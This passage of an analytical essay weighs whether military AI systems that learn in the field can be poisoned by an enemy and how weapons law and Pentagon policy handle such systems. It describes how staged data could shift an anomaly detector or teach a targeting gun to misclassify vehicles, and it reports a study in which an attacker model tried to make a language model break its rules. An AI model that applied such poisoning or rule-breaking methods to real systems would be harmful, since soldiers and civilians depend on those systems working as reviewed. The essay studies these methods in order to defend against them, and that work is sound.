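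Zhang and Cutkosky give a limit on true regret when an attacker corrupts k of T rounds. The limit grows roughly in proportion to √T + k, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so corrupting 100 rounds doubles the limit and corrupting 1,000 makes it eleven times as large. If the attacker corrupts a tenth of all rounds indefinitely, k grows as fast as T, and the average regret per round may never approach zero.

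Their algorithm has one property that would be valuable in a weapon. If the owners choose a default, such as the version they tested, the learner's total loss on the true data will never be much worse than the default's. But they have to set in advance how much corruption to allow for, and a high setting makes the algorithm more cautious. The proof also requires a convex loss, roughly an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks generally don't have.

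Even true regret may measure the wrong thing in war. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) gives the example of a recommendation system, whose owners care about honest users and can ignore how well it serves malicious ones. The owners of a military road sensor care most about detecting enemy vehicles, and the sensor could do very well on ordinary traffic but still miss an enemy column.

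### Freezing the model

The simplest defence is to freeze the model, along with any stored memory such as the capsules in Skylark's robots. After that, nothing an enemy shows the system in the field can poison it.

A frozen model can still be evaded. An enemy who captures one can look for a disguise that fools it, and the disguise will work on every copy until the next release. The NCSC points out that continual learning can make a model a "moving target" for attackers. As conditions change, a frozen model may also become less accurate than a well-designed learning model that is under attack, which happened in the experiments by Su and colleagues.

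Most owners would eventually retrain the model on field data, which makes poisoning possible again, but it could only take effect when a new version is released. Engineers would have time to apply the other defences before each release. They may still miss a careful attack, and any fault in a frozen model stays there until they replace the model.

Whether to freeze a system between releases or let it learn in the field depends on how fast the enemy can change. Freezing a mine-hunting drone's software loses little, but an airborne jammer may have to learn during a flight. Its owners could allow this and, after landing, discard what it learned unless engineers approve it. The enemy could still deceive the jammer during that flight but would have to start again on the next one.

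A road sensor could run a frozen model alongside a learning one and raise an alert if either detects a military vehicle. To hide an armoured vehicle, the enemy would have to poison the learning model and also disguise the vehicle from the frozen one. The enemy could still poison the learning model to cause false alarms, and the operator would have to deal with both models' mistakes.

### Learning from repeated attacks

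The best argument against freezing would be evidence that a live learner can defeat an enemy who keeps changing his methods. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The researchers gave a language model a set of rules and had a second model try to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts in each scenario and learned from its earlier results. Without further training, the defending model kept to its rules in 27.2% of scenarios. After learning online from 100 scenarios with the best method, it kept to them in 75.2%. During training, it averaged 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet reached. Giving the model notes on earlier attacks while keeping its weights fixed didn't help, and it kept to its rules in 24.1% of scenarios.

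The result shows that online learning can help against repeated attempts to deceive a system during use. Fallah and colleagues don't compare it with a model retrained once on the same attacks and then frozen, so the benefit of learning continuously is less clear. They also don't test poisoning. The attacker chose the messages the defender learned from, but he was trying to make it break its rules immediately, not to corrupt what it learned. A separate program judged every answer, and the attacker couldn't change its judgments. A road sensor would need an equally trustworthy source to report what each vehicle really was.

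## What do law and military policy require of a weapon that changes itself?

No treaty in force deals specifically with weapons that learn in the field. Most states have a general duty to check that new weapons are lawful before using them, and the Pentagon has its own rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons. These rules suit periodic retraining fairly well, since lawyers and testers can examine each version before its release. They are harder to apply to online learning because changes take effect before anyone can examine them.

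### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that reviewers can reject a weapon or attach conditions to its use. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but conduct reviews anyway, the United States as a matter of policy. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how any state has dealt with a learning weapon.

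The duty to conduct a legal review covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan takes "means" to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He counts Israel's Lavender software because it helps people choose targets, even though people make the final decision. By the same reasoning, a road sensor that alerts a gun crew needs a legal review, but software that only helps a ship navigate does not.

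Suppose an army connects the road sensor to a gun that fires automatically at any vehicle the model classifies as military. Reviewers of an ordinary gun can rely on soldiers to tell civilians from combatants. Here the software makes that distinction, so the reviewers must also consider whether the gun can be used within the law on targeting. They can examine test results for the version the army will use if the model is frozen, but if it keeps learning, they must also judge versions that don't exist yet.

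### Reviewing behaviour the weapon has not learned

Assaad and McFarland (2023) note that Article 36 requires legal review of a weapon no later than its adoption. To satisfy this with a single review, lawyers would have to anticipate everything the weapon could encounter, how each experience would change it, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. Assaad and McFarland think this is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems, partly because nobody can foresee what a sophisticated enemy will do.

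Many lawyers therefore propose further reviews after the weapon enters service. States that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification could matter legally. Assaad and McFarland see no difficulty in applying this practice to changes a weapon makes to itself.

Later reviews also create a problem, because Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If the gun learns something in May and lawyers examine it in June, it has operated for weeks in a way nobody had reviewed.

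Assaad and McFarland propose that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewers can be confident that the weapon will stay within that range, it never operates in an unreviewed way, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36. Engineers would probably have to restrict the learning to make this possible, so they would need to plan the learning algorithm and the review schedule together.

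Whether the gun needs a new review depends on the legal risk, not on how much the model's weights have changed. It would need no further review if it learned to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle. Assaad and McFarland call this optimisation, because the gun pursues the same goal more efficiently without raising the risk of an unlawful attack. If it instead learns to fire at targets closer to civilians than the first review assumed, it needs a new review, even if it now destroys more of its targets.

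### When the enemy chooses the lessons

Both parts of this argument are harder to apply when an enemy can influence what the gun learns. Reviewers might study ordinary traffic and weather to estimate what it could reasonably learn, but with an enemy involved they have to consider the worst series of events he could stage.

For the simple anomaly detector, reviewers can calculate how long a review stays valid. Suppose the review covers shifts in the detector's centre of up to 0.5r, where r is its radius. At a learning rate of 0.01, 50 well-placed points could move the centre that far. On a road with 200 vehicles a day, an enemy who controlled all the traffic could do this in six hours, so an annual review would be of little use. The reviewers could instead require the software to keep the centre within 0.5r of its reviewed position. Or, if intelligence officers were confident that the enemy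 supplied no more than 10% of the data, the shift he caused would level off at about 0.11r, and the review would remain valid for much longer.

Nobody can do the same calculation for a large neural network. Engineers can limit how much its weights change, but a lawyer can't use that limit to determine which vehicles the gun will now fire at.

An enemy can also make a dangerous change look like optimisation. If he taught the gun to associate radar reflectors with military vehicles, its own records would show an improvement until he put reflectors on milk lorries. Testers would find the danger sooner only if they used examples the enemy hadn't supplied and thought to include a lorry with reflectors.

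Reviewers shouldn't ignore such tricks, even though Buchan notes that they assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Article 37 of the same protocol allows ruses of war, including decoys and camouflage, so an army should expect its enemy to use them. Buchan lists hostile attacks among the difficulties of reviewing AI, and his examples are hacking and disguise, such as altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. He doesn't discuss staged events that change what a weapon learns.

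Field reviews would also be hard to carry out. Assaad and McFarland ask whether reviewers could reach the weapons during combat, and how they could examine every weapon if each learned something different. Buchan thinks commanders and their legal advisers could in principle conduct reviews but may lack the technical knowledge to review AI.

### When does a changed weapon become new?

Some states and scholars want legal reviews to continue throughout a weapon's life. Australia's 2024 guide, for example, extends the review of autonomous weapons to their time in service. But Buchan thinks a weapon needs another review only after a "material change", which depends on the facts of each case. Software that passively defends a network would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack intruders on their own networks, but a drone would not need one if they only made it lighter to save fuel.

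The test of whether a change is material works well for periodic retraining, because lawyers can apply it before the army releases a new version. With online learning, a material change may already be in use by the time anyone notices it. It may also build up from many updates that are each too small to matter. Reviewers would therefore have to compare the weapon with the version they last approved.

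Buchan says reviewers can limit a system to defensive use, to stable and predictable environments, or to direct human control when technical experts can't show that it is explainable, predictable and secure. If no condition is sufficient, the state must not use the weapon. These conditions would help against accidents, but an enemy can make a stable environment unpredictable. Human control helps only if the operator can check the target without relying on the weapon's own classification.

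### Could learning make a weapon more lawful?

If a gun's targeting model is fixed and mistakes lorries with hot engines for military vehicles, it will keep making that mistake until someone replaces the model. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. An army that could safely correct the mistake overnight would find it hard to justify waiting six weeks for a new model.

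William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that can loosen constraints based on the law of targeting (2018, quoted in Assaad and McFarland). For cases in between, he wanted tests to establish the limits of what the weapon could learn.

It is difficult to build a neural network that learns only to be more careful, because the network uses the same weights to classify different types of vehicle. An army could get the same result with two models. The gun would fire only if both a frozen, reviewed model and a learning model classified a vehicle as military. The learning model could then prevent shots, but whatever the enemy taught it, it could not make the gun fire at a vehicle that the frozen model had not classified as military.

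The enemy could still teach the learning model to prevent shots at his own vehicles. This would mostly harm the gun's owners, but if the gun protects a town from attack drones, civilians may die when it doesn't fire.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The directive never mentions learning in use, but five of its requirements bear on the subject:

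| Requirement | With periodic retraining | With online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing against adaptive adversaries | Testers can repeat it for a new version | Tests cover only what the weapon learned during the trial |
| Further testing of each new or revised "operating state" | Testers can do it before release | Depends on whether a learned change counts as a new state |
| New senior review if the algorithms differ substantially | Officials can decide before release | The weapon may differ before anyone asks |
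| Monitoring of changes in the environment, data inputs and use | Can inform the next version | Must work faster than the weapon learns |
| Proof that people can reprogram the system rapidly | Fits well | Useful if people can correct or reset what it learned |

The first requirement is that the weapon work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This wording is broad enough to include poisoning, and the directive's definition of failure covers decoys, false signals and other enemy actions as causes. But a test against an adaptive opponent usually checks only whether he can defeat the weapon that day, so it can miss what he could teach the weapon over several weeks.

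How much retesting a weapon needs when it changes itself depends partly on what counts as a new operating state. Under the Pentagon's directive, any change after a weapon's initial operational tests must undergo enough testing to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state also needs additional tests, as directed by the Pentagon's testing office, which has since lost most of its civilian posts. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A model's weights form a vector, so read literally, the definition makes every update a new state that requires a test. Engineers more often use the term for modes such as searching, tracking and firing, and a weapon can relearn what a tank looks like without gaining a new mode. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* takes the broader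 view and gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require new tests.

Under the third requirement, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to put it outside the original approvals. If a weapon modifies itself in the field, officials can't approve the new version before it is developed. They could, however, write the original approval to cover a stated range of learning, much as Assaad and McFarland propose for legal reviews.

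The rule on monitoring is the most useful against poisoning because it specifically includes changes in data inputs that could contribute to failures. Such monitoring might have detected an unusual number of hot-engined lorries. The rule on reprogramming requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which helps engineers remove a fault that an enemy has taught the weapon. However, rapid reprogramming could also help poisoned data reach the weapon if engineers rush their checks.

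### What the rules leave out

The Department of Defense directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon system. DefenseScoop (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, as saying that other policies already covered cyber systems. Some systems that the directive does cover don't need senior review, including weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator, certain supervised defences, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

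The last exemption probably covers a jammer used against radars. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual probably leaves out learning jammers too, so the systems most likely to learn in combat may face the fewest special checks. A jammer that counts as a weapon would still need the directive's ordinary tests.

| System | Article 36, on Buchan's reading | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Road sensor that alerts a gun crew | Needs review | Probably excluded |
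| Gun that fires on the sensor's classification | Needs review | Included, usually with senior review |
| Learning jammer used against radars | Probably needs review | Included if it counts as a weapon, without senior review |
| Passive network defence | Probably no review until someone modifies it to attack | Excluded |
| Software that suggests targets | Needs review | Excluded unless part of a weapon system |

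*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for closing one of these gaps by treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. The term would then cover software that an enemy could poison long before anyone fires a weapon.

In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and the requirements that officials verify before a weapon enters service, including the monitoring of data inputs. The waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate section on testing, which includes a more general duty to monitor changes. According to the summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must give notice of any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon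 had been required to undergo senior review, even without a waiver.

### A revision and a new command

In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2023 version was still the latest when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the order that summer. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

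The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but one passage could strictly limit weapons that learn. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An enemy who poisons a weapon through staged events modifies it in this sense. Read literally, the passage would therefore rule out any weapon whose behaviour an enemy could substantially change this way. It may be aimed mainly at suppliers, however, since it refers to enforcement through contracts.

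Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could weaken existing safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he said that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. If a weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might restrict American access to its bases. An enemy could therefore benefit from corrupting a weapon even if doing so never helped its own forces in battle.

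On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it should reach an initial capability by October 2027, although it needs legislation and other reforms. Its approved mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and making adaptation part of operations. This doesn't itself change the rules for learning weapons, and "adaptation" could mean faster retraining. But the 2023 directive assigns most design and testing duties to the armed services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to give it those duties too.

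### Britain's emphasis on oversight

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets its rules for dependable AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. For a system that learns in service, someone would have to oversee the learning as well as approve each shot, because an officer who only approves shots may never see the vehicles that the weapon has learned to ignore.

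The ministry's earlier statement on weapons reviews is more definite. Buchan quotes it as requiring a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which is stricter than his own test of material change. Applied literally to online learning, the ministry's rule could require a legal review after every update, though lawyers might reasonably decide that a tiny update doesn't change the weapon's capability.

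### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. This prohibition would probably cover a gun that learned freely from passing traffic. It might not cover a gun whose learning model could only prevent shots, because the owners could state in advance the limits of what it would attack. The committee also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit what other autonomous weapons can target and where and how long they can be used. These limits would reduce the harm a poisoned weapon could do, even if nobody detected the poisoning.

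States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2018, China proposed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations. Another was that nobody can stop the device once it has started. A ban that applied only to weapons with all five characteristics would therefore not cover a learning weapon that people could switch off.

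In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate from a draft text produced in the talks. Buchan wrote in 2026 that states were still considering whether a new treaty was needed. The expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

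### How civil aviation treats learning in service

Aviation regulators have addressed learning in service more directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval. It excludes systems that keep learning in service, so a manufacturer can't use the guidance to get one approved.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It treats their safety assurance as separate problems and favours introducing AI in small steps, beginning with lower-risk uses. The American regulator thus leaves more room for learning in service but hasn't offered a finished method for approving it.

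Weapons call for more caution than airliners in one respect, because people try to mislead weapons far more often. But a jammer may not be able to wait for its next approved software update, whereas an airliner loses little by waiting.

### Prohibit, limit or rely on existing rules?

A state could prohibit field learning in any function that selects or attacks targets. The ban would be simple to explain to engineers and would prevent an enemy from using staged events to change those functions between releases. It fits the Red Cross's concern about predictability, and engineers could still improve the weapon through periodic retraining. The disadvantage would be greatest where the enemy changes faster than engineers can retrain. The state would also have to decide whether a jammer's choice of technique counts as targeting, and whether the ban covers a road sensor that sends information to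 a gun crew. If it exempted the sensor, an enemy could still corrupt the information the crew uses to attack.

Assaad and McFarland would permit learning within reviewed limits. This approach preserves some of the benefit of learning, including the chance to correct mistakes that endanger civilians. It works best if engineers can enforce a limit however hostile the data, as with the two-model gun or a cap on the simple detector's movement. It is much less convincing for a single large neural network that controls both what a weapon fires at and what it ignores, because reviewers could not reliably say what the network could learn by next month.

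Others would rely on existing law and policy, because the law of war applies to a weapon whatever technology it uses, and a rule about one technique may soon go out of date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions instead of rebuilding them. But Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's current directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

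Few states are known to conduct weapons reviews, and they publish little about them, which weakens the case for relying on existing rules to govern learning weapons. Important terms are also unclear, though states could clarify them without a new treaty. For example, the Pentagon could state in the next revision of its policy whether a change in a model's weights creates a new operating state, and how large a learned change must be to require a new senior review.
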